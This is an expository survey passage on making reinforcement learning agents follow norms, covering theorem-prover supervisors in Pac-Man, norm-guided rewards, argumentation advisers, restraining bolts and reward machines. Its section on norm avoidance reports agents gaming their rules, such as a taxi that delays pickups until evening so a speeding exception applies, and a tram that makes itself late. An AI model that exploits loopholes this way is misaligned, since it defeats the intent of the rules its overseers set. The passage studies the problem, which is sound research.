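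For a simple ban, the score ranks moves by how few rules they break. If the same $n$ rules apply to every move the supervisor tests, a move that defeats $d$ of them scores $(n-d)-d = n-2d$, which is highest when $d$ is lowest. But $n$ can differ between moves, because a violation can trigger further duties. Suppose one move breaks one rule and satisfies two, and so scores 1. Another breaks two rules but fulfils the extra duties this triggers, so it satisfies four rules in all and scores 2. The supervisor prefers the second move although it breaks more norms.

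Neufeld acknowledges in the 2023 thesis that there is no general proof that this version minimises violations. The thesis adds a second version of the supervisor, which treats each move as a fact and counts everything that is then obligatory but false. Neufeld proves that the second version always picks a move with the fewest violations. It has to run the prover for every possible move at every step, whereas the first version usually runs it only once per step.

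Even a correct count of violations is a poor measure of how wrong an act is, because it treats trivial and serious norms alike. A designer can also double a ban's weight by accident, by writing it as two rules. Neufeld uses this doubling deliberately in a norm base called "unfair vegan", which contains the ban on eating ghosts and a second ban on eating the blue one. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, and it ate both blue ghosts when it had no orange one to eat instead.

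So copying a rule works as a crude weight, but the number of copies needed depends on the other rules in the norm base. If one move can break twenty minor rules, the designer needs at least twenty-one copies of the serious rule to outweigh them, and has to recount whenever someone adds a minor rule.

### What the supervisor changed

Neufeld and colleagues trained each agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 games per condition. They used two policies. The "hungry" policy distinguishes scared ghosts from dangerous ones and has learned to eat the scared ones. The "safe" policy has learned to avoid all ghosts, without distinguishing between the two kinds.

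| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Off | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | On | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | Off | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | On | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With the supervisor on, the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from about 1,740. Its average score fell by 398 points per game, of which about 340 were the value of the ghosts it no longer ate. Its win rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within what chance would produce over 1,000 games.

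The safe policy makes this result look less impressive. Without a supervisor, it ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored about as much as the supervised hungry agent. A designer who only wanted Pac-Man to avoid eating ghosts could have prevented most of the eating by leaving out of the agent's input which ghosts were scared.

But that approach works for only one rule. An agent that can't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones has no way to eat the orange ghost while sparing the blue one, which is the only ghost off limits in the "vegetarian" version. The supervisor can enforce this version on the hungry agent with a small edit to the norm base and no retraining. Over 1,000 games, the supervised agent ate no blue ghosts and an average of 0.79 orange ones per game, with a mean score of 1343.8.

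Neufeld and colleagues also compare their results with those of Noothigattu's group, which reported a mean score of 1268.52 and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. The results are close, but the Noothigattu group's figures come from only 100 games, played with the ghost-sparing policy alone, without the program that switches between policies.

### Why Pac-Man still ate some ghosts

Whenever no compliant move exists, the supervisor saves the positions and the possible moves in a violation report. Neufeld and colleagues found from these reports that nearly all the violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost closing in on each side. The one exception in 2,000 games happened in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. Standing still doesn't help in either case, because a ghost can walk into Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues argue that no other deadlock is possible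 under the vegan rule, since two ghosts can't block a junction with three or more exits.

In all these deadlocks every move had the same score, so the lesser-evil rule did nothing and the policy chose which ghost to eat.

Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without a violation report. If it enters the cell of a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost, the game first makes the ghost scared and then decides who eats whom. The supervisor checks the move before this happens, when the ghost isn't scared, so no rule forbids it and the agent complies with the norm base. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to someone who commits to an act they believe is right, only for circumstances to change before it takes effect.

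They discovered this case in a run of 100 vegetarian games, in which the agent ate one blue ghost. They then added a rule against entering the dangerous cells when a ghost is near, and in the next 100 games the agent ate none. The new rule may not explain the improvement. In the later 1,000-game tests, the agent ate no blue ghosts with or without it, probably because that agent had trained for longer and no longer wandered into the dead end.

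Short tests can also overstate compliance. In the 2021 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues reported that the hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100 games under the vegan rule. The 43 ghosts were eaten only in the longer run, which used a differently trained agent.

### Permissions, conflicts and duties after a breach

The supervisor starts from a fresh set of facts at every step, so it can't apply a norm that depends on past events unless something records them. Neufeld and colleagues add facts that persist for the rest of the game, such as "Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost". These facts record what has happened, as the "owing" state does in the shopping automaton.

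With this memory they test two strong permissions, written as defeaters, to a rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Under "all-or-nothing", once Pac-Man has eaten one ghost it may eat any number of others. Under "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour. In 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts under "all-or-nothing", and committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts under "switch". The extra ghosts were legal because the first violation had triggered the permission. These permissions are odd, since the agent benefits from breaking the rule, but the supervisor applied them as written.

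Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation rates significantly higher than under the plain vegan rule, where Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts. They suggest that the points for eating legal ghosts led the learning part of the agent into situations where it couldn't avoid eating a forbidden one, and they propose withholding rewards that result from a violation. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because with events this rare a gap between 43 and 55 could easily arise by chance.

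Neufeld also tests two directly conflicting rules. The agent must not eat ghosts, but it must eat an orange ghost if one is in range, and the second rule is stronger. The thesis reports that this agent ate 0.034 orange ghosts per game, which is strange for an agent required to eat them. Its mean score of 1343.5 is nearly the same as that of the vegetarian agent, which ate 0.79. The ghost count is probably a misprint, so it's hard to say how well the agent followed the stronger rule.

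For the contrary-to-duty case, Neufeld and colleagues adapt the gentle murder paradox by adding a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They take one position from an earlier violation report, with a scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. Under the vegan rule alone, going east, going west and stopping are equally bad. With the new duty, going east or west breaks two rules and stopping breaks one, so the supervisor recommends stopping.

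This example covers a single position rather than a batch of games, but it shows how the supervisor handles a problem that the LTL formulas could not. The supervisor counts the two rules separately, so the second still matters after the agent has broken the first.

The merchant game confirms this. Neufeld ran the second version of the supervisor on the pacifist merchant. The merchant crossed the dangerous area it couldn't avoid, gave up its goods when the bandits attacked, and then took the safe path around the other one. Neither set of LTL formulas had produced this path. The result comes from a single run because the game is deterministic.

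### Looking one move ahead

The supervisor checks only whether the next move could break a norm, so it needs no model of how the maze will change. Unlike a shield with an abstract model of the environment, it therefore can't steer the agent away from a corridor where two ghosts are about to meet.

A designer can try to compensate by forbidding the dangerous situation. Neufeld and colleagues do this with a "cautious" norm base that bans Pac-Man from the power pellets, so that no ghost ever becomes scared. Power pellets don't count as food, so Pac-Man could still win without them. The agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, with a mean score of 28.36. An "over-cautious" version closes off regions of three by four cells around the power pellets. These regions contain food, so winning is impossible, and the agent lost all 1,000 games.

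The cautious agent did so badly partly because the banned cells act as extra walls, which gives the ghosts more places to corner it. It also learned its Q-values in a game where it could walk through those cells, so it keeps ranking highest a move that the supervisor removes. If its second choice is to stop, it stands still until the situation changes or a ghost eats it.

The vegan rule can hurt performance just as much in a smaller maze. In the five-by-three game, Neufeld found that the supervisor prevented all ghost-eating but cut the share of games won from 68.5% to 46.6% and the mean score from 441.71 to 25.22. Neufeld suggests that a small maze has few safe cells, so a blocked move is more often fatal. The hungry agent's steady win rate in the large maze may therefore depend a lot on having room to take another route.

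The checks also take time, since the agent waits for the prover before every move. On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. The search for a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about three metres in 114 milliseconds. These times are for theories that rarely had more than 50 rules. Neufeld and colleagues accept that the method will suit applications where transparency and oversight matter more than speed.

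Faster hardware would not fix the supervisor's short horizon. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route leads down a one-way street to a private road it may not enter. The supervisor allows the car to enter the one-way street. At the end of the street, the car can either trespass or reverse illegally, and the supervisor can only count the rules each option breaks. A car that had learned the ban while learning to plan routes could have turned off earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore brings the prover into training.

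## Training an agent on a theorem prover's verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduces a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The theorem prover still checks the agent's moves, but during training it doesn't remove any of them. Instead, the agent receives a second reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$R_V(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the prover derives that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

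The penalty $p$ is a negative number, which Neufeld sets to −1. The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden moves. In the main test, Pac-Man has a single duty, to be benevolent. Under one constitutive norm, eating a person is not benevolent, and under another, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives from these norms which moves to penalise in each position.

### Two sets of Q-values

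The agent learns one Q-function for points, $Q_R$, and another for violations, $Q_V$. $Q_R$ has the ordinary Q-learning update. The update for $Q_V$ is the same, with $R_V$ in place of the game's reward:

$$Q_V(s,a) \leftarrow Q_V(s,a) + \alpha \left[ R_V(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_V(s',a') - Q_V(s,a) \right]$$

Neufeld compares two rules for choosing an action. With a weighted sum, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_R(s,a) + w\,Q_V(s,a)$ for some positive weight $w$. With a lexicographic order, the agent keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then picks the one with the highest $Q_R$. Both rules are meant to produce an "ethical-optimal" policy, which earns the most reward of all the policies that minimise violations.

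If the most rewarding action in $s'$ is forbidden, the ordinary update for $Q_R$ counts points that an obedient agent will never collect. A designer can avoid this by having both updates use the action that the agent's own rule would choose in $s'$.

Training helps the self-driving car avoid the one-way street that leads to a private road. Suppose the car reaches the end of the street two moves after a junction. Trespassing and reversing there both have a $Q_V$ of −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving on from the middle of the street has a $Q_V$ of −0.9, and entering the street at the junction has a $Q_V$ of −0.81. Turning off at the junction has a $Q_V$ of 0, so a lexicographic agent turns off, no matter how much faster the street would be.

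The agent learns this by breaking the rules. The update uses the value of the best next action, so the penalty can't affect the values of earlier positions on the street until the car has tried both trespassing and reversing. Breaking the rules to learn may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real road.

Discounting also gives distant violations less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, two violations twenty moves away count for about 0.24 in total, so the agent prefers them to one violation now. Alcaraz therefore advises setting $\gamma$ to 1 for $Q_V$ when every run ends.

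### What the trained agents did

Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in the five-by-three maze and tested them on 1,000. In the larger maze, where the norm base protects both ghosts, training took 300 games. That maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agents estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step.

| Maze | Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
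|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Points only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Small | Norm-guided, either rule | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Small | Points only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Small | Norm-guided, either rule | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Large | Points only | Off | 90.8% | 1545.91 | 1.669 |
| Large | Norm-guided, weighted sum | Off | 91.9% | 1228.40 | 0.034 |
| Large | Points only | On | 91.1% | 1216.41 | 0.043 |
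| Large | Norm-guided, weighted sum | On | 90.4% | 1204.47 | 0.021 |

Obedience barely lowered the trained agent's score in the small maze. It ate 0.71 fewer ghosts per game than the points-only agent, which lost it about 142 points, but it won 13.5 percentage points more of its games. A win earns 500 points and a defeat deducts 500, so the extra wins were worth about 135 points per game. The points-only agent had been risking defeat to chase the ghost. Filtering that agent's moves had lowered its score by more than 400 points per game.

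The trained agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor switched on, the same agent ate one, in the accidental collision at a power pellet that the supervisor can't predict. Nearly all the violations were therefore avoidable, so training had not found the ethical-optimal policy that the theory guarantees. The guarantee assumes exact Q-values, and 9,000 games were evidently too few to learn them.

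Neufeld concludes that training works better than filtering in the larger maze, presumably because the trained agent learns to avoid some of the corridors where two ghosts can trap it. In 1,000 games, the trained agent ate 34 ghosts and the filtered agent ate 43, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that was both trained and filtered ate 21, which is stronger evidence that the two methods complement each other.

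Neufeld also added a permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, both retrained agents returned to exactly the points-only results, as expected, because the prover no longer penalised anything. In the larger maze, the permission at first had no effect. The agent's features didn't record a ghost's colour, so it couldn't learn to spare only the orange one. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A supervised agent without the colour features ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones, because the supervisor uses the norms' labels directly.

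### Whether the size of the penalty matters

Neufeld claims that the method is effective "regardless of the magnitude of the punishment we assign". The proof is that making the penalty ten times larger also makes the expected total of penalties ten times larger under every policy. This leaves the ranking of policies by violations unchanged, so a policy that is best for one penalty size is also best for any other.

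This is enough for the lexicographic agent, which compares violation values only with each other. The weighted sum compares them with points, so if $w$ is 1, only a penalty above 193 keeps Pac-Man off the ghost in the earlier worked example. Only the product of penalty and weight matters, so a penalty of 1 with a weight of 200 has the same effect as a penalty of 200 with a weight of 1. Neufeld guarantees that a suitable weight exists for the weighted sum, but a designer who fixes the penalty at 1 still has to find that weight.

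The proof also assumes one penalty for every violation. If a designer wants murder to count for more than littering, the ratio between their penalties matters even for a lexicographic agent that adds them up. A tolerance also has to change with the penalty. For example, an agent that accepts any action with a $Q_V$ above −0.5 will accept an action that is sure to cause a violation if the penalty is only 0.1.

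Ignoring the size of the penalty can make an agent too cautious. The lexicographic and weighted-sum agents learned the same policy in the small maze, but in the larger one the lexicographic agent stayed at its starting position, where it had no chance of violating the norm. Under a strict order, no number of points can justify even a tiny risk of a violation. The weighted-sum agent accepted some risk and won 91.9% of its games.

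### What training gives up

Unlike the supervisor, a trained agent has its norms built into $Q_V$, so adding a norm requires retraining. Norm-guided learning also runs the prover at every training step. At the 1.1 milliseconds that SPINdle averaged in the supervisor's tests, a million steps would take about 18 minutes of proving. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) proposes a "normative filter", a function that stands in for the prover so that the prover doesn't have to run at every step of training or use.

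The penalty also carries less information than the supervisor's lesser-evil score did. Suppose an agent ought to do $a$, and if it doesn't, it ought to do $b$. It can also do $c$, but it can take only one action at a time, so the duty to do $a$ forbids both $b$ and $c$. The prover treats the prohibition on $b$ as a strict consequence, which defeats the duty to do $b$. Actions $b$ and $c$ then earn the same penalty, and the agent has no reason to prefer $b$. Neufeld calls such contrary-to-duty cases the more problematic limitation and suggests graded penalties that depend on how much of the norm base an action violates.

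Conflicts between norms cause a milder problem. A parent who speeds to save a dying child gets no penalty, because the stronger norm defeats the speed limit. That seems right for an emergency nobody could have prevented. But an agent whose earlier choices created the conflict gets no penalty either, so it doesn't learn to avoid such situations.

### Written norms and observed behaviour

Wu and Lin's *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) instead uses observed human behaviour to shape the ethical part of the reward. Neufeld cites it among several methods that assign rewards and punishments, and objects that such work includes little discussion of why they are assigned as they are.

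The difference between learning from people's behaviour and learning from a prover's verdicts matters most when the observed people break the rule. Suppose most drivers at a junction roll through the stop sign. A reward that favours common behaviour will favour rolling through, and more data from the same junction will only reinforce that preference. The prover penalises rolling through however many people do it. If only a few drivers break the rule, learning from the majority may still work, as it did for Noothigattu's group, whose demonstrator made occasional mistakes.

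Alcaraz raises a similar objection to Scheutz and Little's method, which infers obligations from recorded behaviour. The method assumes that nobody in the data disregards the norms. It also can't separate norms from habits. People who take an item from a shop pay for it, and people going to the tenth floor take the lift, but only paying is a duty. Alcaraz grants that the method has one clear advantage, since nobody can make a mistake in writing the norms down. With norm-guided learning, a mistake in the norm base becomes a mistake in the reward.

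### Advisers who argue about each norm

Alcaraz's thesis compares an agent that will do anything for a reward to Pinocchio, and its adviser to Jiminy Cricket. It keeps Neufeld's two Q-functions but replaces the theorem prover with a set of advisers. Each adviser is a small program that represents a stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, and contains the arguments the stakeholder considers relevant to each norm.

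The advisers judge the state that the agent has reached after its action. Take the rule against stopping on the road:

1. Each adviser derives its arguments from the facts. The taxi company's adviser argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the rule. The police adviser argues that there is a parking spot nearby, which attacks the taxi company's exception.
2. The program combines the arguments and attacks into one graph.
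3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. Here it accepts the parking spot, rejects the exception, and so reinstates the rule. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie.
4. If the rule survives and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives −1.

In Alcaraz's example, a taxi that has learned from such judgements is approaching a customer. Stopping at once is worth 100 points but breaks the parking rule. Driving to the parking spot at 70 kilometres per hour is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 is worth 60 and at 30 is worth 40, and both are legal. Under the lexicographic order, the taxi drives at 50.

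The advisers are needed only in training. A company can remove them from the finished taxi to keep their contents private, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators.

Alcaraz tested the agent, a taxi, in a ten-by-ten grid with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In another version, an override switched the speed limit back on at random, even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to obey it. An operator can therefore switch a norm on or off after training, provided the agent trained with it, which recovers a little of the supervisor's flexibility. A variant that tolerates one expected violation took a short cut over the pavement and earned more than the strict agent. These tests are modest, since Alcaraz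 judged the final behaviour by watching a separate run and compared the strict and tolerant agents only with each other.

### Making the exception apply

One of the taxi agents learned to exploit a loophole. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi was allowed to speed. In a version of the game with no penalty for waiting without a passenger, the agent waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points and committed no violations.

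Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. $Q_V$ can't detect it because there is no violation to penalise when an exception applies. To address this, he also tracks how likely each action is to bring an exception into force and whether the agent then does what the norm would otherwise have forbidden. An agent is responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The simplest version gives first priority to avoiding violations, then to avoiding the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, then to reward.

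Alcaraz tested three versions on six small problems he wrote himself. In one problem, a tram may speed only when it is late, so it makes itself late by waiting at a stop to collect more passengers, and then speeds. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, the simplest version in four, and the most elaborate in all six. But the most elaborate version needs a designer to label the agent's legitimate goals, so that it can tell a tram that waits in order to speed from one that waits because the stop is busy. Alcaraz states that no existing method is guaranteed to prevent norm avoidance.

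His definition covers exceptions that the agent brings about. It doesn't cover avoiding a norm's trigger, as when a reader never borrows a book and so never has to return one. Such avoidance is usually harmless. But a ban on speeding with an exception for late taxis permits the same conduct as a ban on speeding for taxis that are on time. Under the second wording, the taxi that waits for evening is only avoiding the trigger, so the definition no longer covers it.

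## Restraining bolts and reward machines

The theorem prover evaluates each move using only current facts, so enforcing a duty to pay for something taken earlier requires a separate memory. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent an automaton's state as this memory and rewards the agent when a temporal formula is true. The name comes from the devices that owners in Star Wars attach to droids to limit their actions.

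The bolt belongs to an authority that doesn't need to know how the agent works. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can observe its own position and the locations of the items and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It can't tell guests apart or remember who has had what, so on its own it learns to bring any item to any person by the shortest path. The authority wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. It checks this with separate sensors that detect each guest's identity, age and received items. The robot never sees the resulting propositions, which De Giacomo and colleagues call fluents. The bolt gives it only some extra reward and the current state of each formula's automaton.

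### What LDLf adds to LTLf

The authority can write its formulas in LTLf or in linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions as patterns for sequences of steps. In a pattern, a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means zero or more repetitions. The formula $\langle\varrho\rangle\varphi$ is true if some sequence starting at the current step matches the pattern $\varrho$ and $\varphi$ is true where that sequence ends.

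Suppose a night guard must check a door on the first step and on every second step after that, and may also check it in between. In LDLf this duty is

$$\neg\langle(\textit{true};\textit{true})^*;\neg\textit{check}\rangle\,tt$$

where $tt$ is a formula that is always true. The pattern matches an even number of steps followed by a step without a check, and the formula says that no such stretch exists. No LTLf formula is equivalent. LTLf can require another check two steps after each check, but then a single voluntary check in between would oblige the guard to check at every step from then on. In terms of classical logic, LTLf is as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces. LDLf is as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of steps, such as the even ones.

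Every LDLf formula also has an equivalent automaton, so the rest of the method is the same for both languages. The guard's automaton needs only three states: "due", "optional" and "missed".

### Building the extended MDP

Take the shop rule $\Box(\textit{take} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{pay})$ and an agent that fetches one item. Its own state records which cell it occupies on a 12-by-9 floor and whether it is carrying the item, which gives $108 \times 2 = 216$ states. None of them records whether it has paid. The construction adds this in four steps:

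1. Turn the formula into its automaton, with the states "owing" and "clear", of which "clear" is accepting.
2. Add the automaton's state $q$ to the agent's state $s$. There are now $2 \times 216 = 432$ extended states $(q,s)$.
3. After each move, let the automaton read the new fluents and go from $q$ to $q'$.
4. If $q'$ is an accepting state, add the formula's reward $r$ to the agent's own reward.

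For $m$ formulas, with $F_i$ the accepting states of the $i$-th automaton, the new reward is

$$R'(q_1,\dots,q_m,s,a,q'_1,\dots,q'_m,s') = R(s,a,s') + \sum_{i:\,q'_i \in F_i} r_i$$

A restraining bolt rewards the agent after every move that leaves an automaton in an accepting state. To give the reward only once, the designer can add to the formula a fluent, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends. An agent that never takes anything still receives the reward. Later work on norms avoids this fault by penalising violations.

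Suppose the bolt adds a reward of 20 at the exit if the automaton is in "clear". The agent earns 10 for leaving with the item and loses 1 per move. It is carrying the item and stands one move from the exit and one move from the till, where it pays on arrival. If it hasn't paid, leaving at once earns $10 - 1 = 9$, while going to the till, coming back and leaving earns $10 + 20 - 3 = 27$. If it has already paid, leaving at once earns 29, while making a second trip to the till first earns 27. The best move depends on the automaton's state, so an agent that observes only its cell and whether it is carrying the item can't choose the best move in both cases.

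The number of extended states is the number of agent states times the product of the automata's sizes. Ten rules with two automaton states each would expand the 216 agent states to $216 \times 2^{10} = 221{,}184$ extended states.

### The equivalence theorem and its conditions

The reward for a temporal formula depends on the whole history, so the original process is no longer an MDP. De Giacomo and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi that a process with such rewards is equivalent to its extended MDP. Corresponding states have the same transition probabilities, and corresponding traces earn the same rewards. Every policy for one therefore has a counterpart for the other that earns the same reward, and the agent can use ordinary Q-learning on the extended states without knowing the formulas.

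That theorem applies when the agent can observe everything the formulas mention. In their main result, De Giacomo and colleagues extend it to hidden fluents, showing that the agent can learn an optimal policy from only its own features and the automaton states. They assume that the next features and fluents depend only on the current ones and the action, and that the bolt updates the automata correctly.

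The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Once the automaton states, the agent's own state and its action are known, the current fluents must give no further information about what happens next. De Giacomo and colleagues infer this from the fact that the old automaton state and the new fluents determine the new automaton state. The inference fails because the old fluents could still influence the new ones.

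For example, suppose an adult and a minor swap seats at random between parties. When the robot brings a beer to the left-hand seat, it can't tell from its own features or the automaton's state who is sitting there. The same action in the same extended state breaks the rule at some parties but not others, so the robot can learn only the average result. The problem didn't arise in the actual experiment because people sat in fixed, known positions.

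### What the bolted agents learned

De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. In the arcade game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The agents observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks. One agent, which could also fire at bricks, learned to clear a four-by-six wall in order in a five-minute run. Another, which could only move the paddle, learned to do this with a four-by-five wall in an hour.

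In Sapientino, a children's game, a small robot drives over a five-by-seven grid and beeps to mark a visit to a cell. The robots could sense their position and heading but not colours. One bolt required visits to two cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed colour order. A robot that could move in any direction learned these 14 visits in a three-minute run. A robot that had to turn before driving took an hour to learn a stricter version with 21 visits. The party robot, with two guests and four deliveries, found a compliant policy after about a minute. De Giacomo and colleagues also report that the Sapientino agent learned several tasks in a Minecraft-like world when they gave it a different bolt, but they don't show those results.

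The researchers chose each time limit so that training would always find a compliant policy. The tests therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The researchers also didn't compare an agent's own reward with and without the bolt, so how much reward it loses by obeying is unknown.

### What "as much as possible" guarantees

The agent maximises the expected total of its own rewards and the bolt's, so it does not always learn to conform "as much as possible" to the bolt, as De Giacomo and colleagues claim it does. If the till in the shop is $d$ moves away instead of one, paying earns $29 - 2d$ and leaving without paying still earns 9. The optimal policy is therefore to steal once the till is more than ten moves away. As with penalties, the right size for the bolt's rewards depends on the agent's other rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues do not address how to choose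 this size, but later work calculates it.

The authority may choose any features and any formula, including one the agent has no means of satisfying, and no reward can change that. As De Giacomo and colleagues put it, "You can't teach pigs to fly". Unlike a shield, a restraining bolt therefore doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training. Verifying that a finished policy satisfies the formula requires a model of how the agent's actions change the fluents and a model checker, a program that examines every possible run. Training needs no such model, because the simulator produces the fluents as the agent acts, so a bolt is much easier to attach than a shield.

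### Reward machines

In 2018 a group in Toronto introduced the reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that someone has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine has states, a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the labels, and a reward output. The output is a number in the simple version, while in the general version each machine state outputs a reward function that can also depend on the agent's state and action.

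Their main example is an office where the agent must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. The machine has two non-terminal states, so a 12-by-9 grid gives $2 \times 108 = 216$ extended states in which the agent still has to act.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | None of those below | No coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| No coffee | Reaches coffee | Has coffee | 0 | 0 |
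| No coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 | 0.9 |
| Has coffee | None of those below | Has coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 | 2 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee. Plain Q-learning on the extended MDP learns only that this move earned no reward in the state "no coffee". But an agent with access to the machine can also work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 in the state "has coffee". Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each move, it updates the Q-values for every machine state. If all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, this move raises the value of entering the office with coffee to 0.5 before the agent has ever found any coffee.

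The method is sound because carrying coffee changes the reward for a move but not where the move leads. With a table of Q-values, CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every extended state.

The last column of the table comes from automated reward shaping, which gives the agent feedback before it finishes the task. A program first treats the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "has coffee" is worth 1 and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The potential $\Phi$ of a machine state is minus this value, or 0 for a terminal state, and a move from $u$ to $u'$ earns

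$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

The agent then receives a reward of $0.9 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ per step for moving around without coffee and 0.1 for moving around with it, so it has a small incentive to fetch the coffee.

Shaping adds 0.9 to the return of every policy, so the best policy is still the best, even though breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 or 1. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first move earns 0.9 in total, and so does an agent that wanders forever without coffee, because $0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.09 + \dots = 0.9$. An agent that reaches the coffee on its second move and the office on its fourth earns $0.09 + 0 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629$. Without shaping, the three would have earned 0, 0 and 0.729. Halfway through training, however, an agent may well have discovered the quick reward for breaking decorations but not yet the larger one for delivering coffee.

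Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on four office tasks. It quickly learned to solve all of them optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning on the same extended MDP. They also tested it on a simulated cheetah robot that had to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps per episode. Without CRM, the same deep learning algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, or more than three days of training.

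CRM was unreliable on a one-way run with a single reward at the finish, because the imagined experiences rarely included a reward. It also needs more computation per step. With CRM, a single office task took 11.9 seconds to learn instead of 2.5, and ten tasks in a game about touching coloured balls took 23.4 hours instead of 3.1. Shaping helped in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones.

### Defining a task and restraining one

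Restraining bolts and reward machines are mathematically close. A reward machine can reproduce a bolt by running all the bolt's automata in parallel and adding up the rewards of those in accepting states.

Restraining bolts and reward machines differ in who writes the automaton and what the agent sees. The designer of a reward machine writes the whole reward and gives the learning program full access to it. A restraining bolt comes from an outside authority and adds to rewards the agent already has. The bolted agent sees the automaton's state but not its transitions or the fluents, so it can't compute counterfactual experiences itself, although the authority could do so and send them to the agent.

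Restraining bolts and reward machines also differ in purpose. The reward machine for the coffee task defines the task itself and includes the ban on breaking decorations, and a breach ends the episode. Without the machine, the agent would have no goal. A norm should restrain an agent that already has something to do, and one should be able to remove or replace the norm while keeping the agent. The Breakout and party bolts fit this description, but the Sapientino bolts don't, because without them the robot has nothing to do but drive around the grid.

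### When the labels are wrong

Both methods assume correct labels, and a wrong label has a lasting effect because it changes the automaton's state. A single false report of *pay* moves the shop automaton to "clear", and the agent then leaves without paying. Toro Icarte and colleagues named noisy labels as an open problem. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats this as a problem of partial observability, in which the agent can't be sure which state the machine is in, and shows that naive solutions have pitfalls.

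Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show that even an accurate sensor can produce many false reports. Two of the 108 cells in their office environment contain coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. If the agent visited each cell once, it could expect 1.98 correct reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones. A report of coffee is therefore correct with a probability of only $1.98 / 3.04 = 0.65$.

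Their agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of picking one. After the alarm, it assigns probability 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee", and its policy takes these probabilities as input. A simpler alternative is to accept any label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. In a test where each alarm was right with probability 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every alarm and the agent learned nothing.

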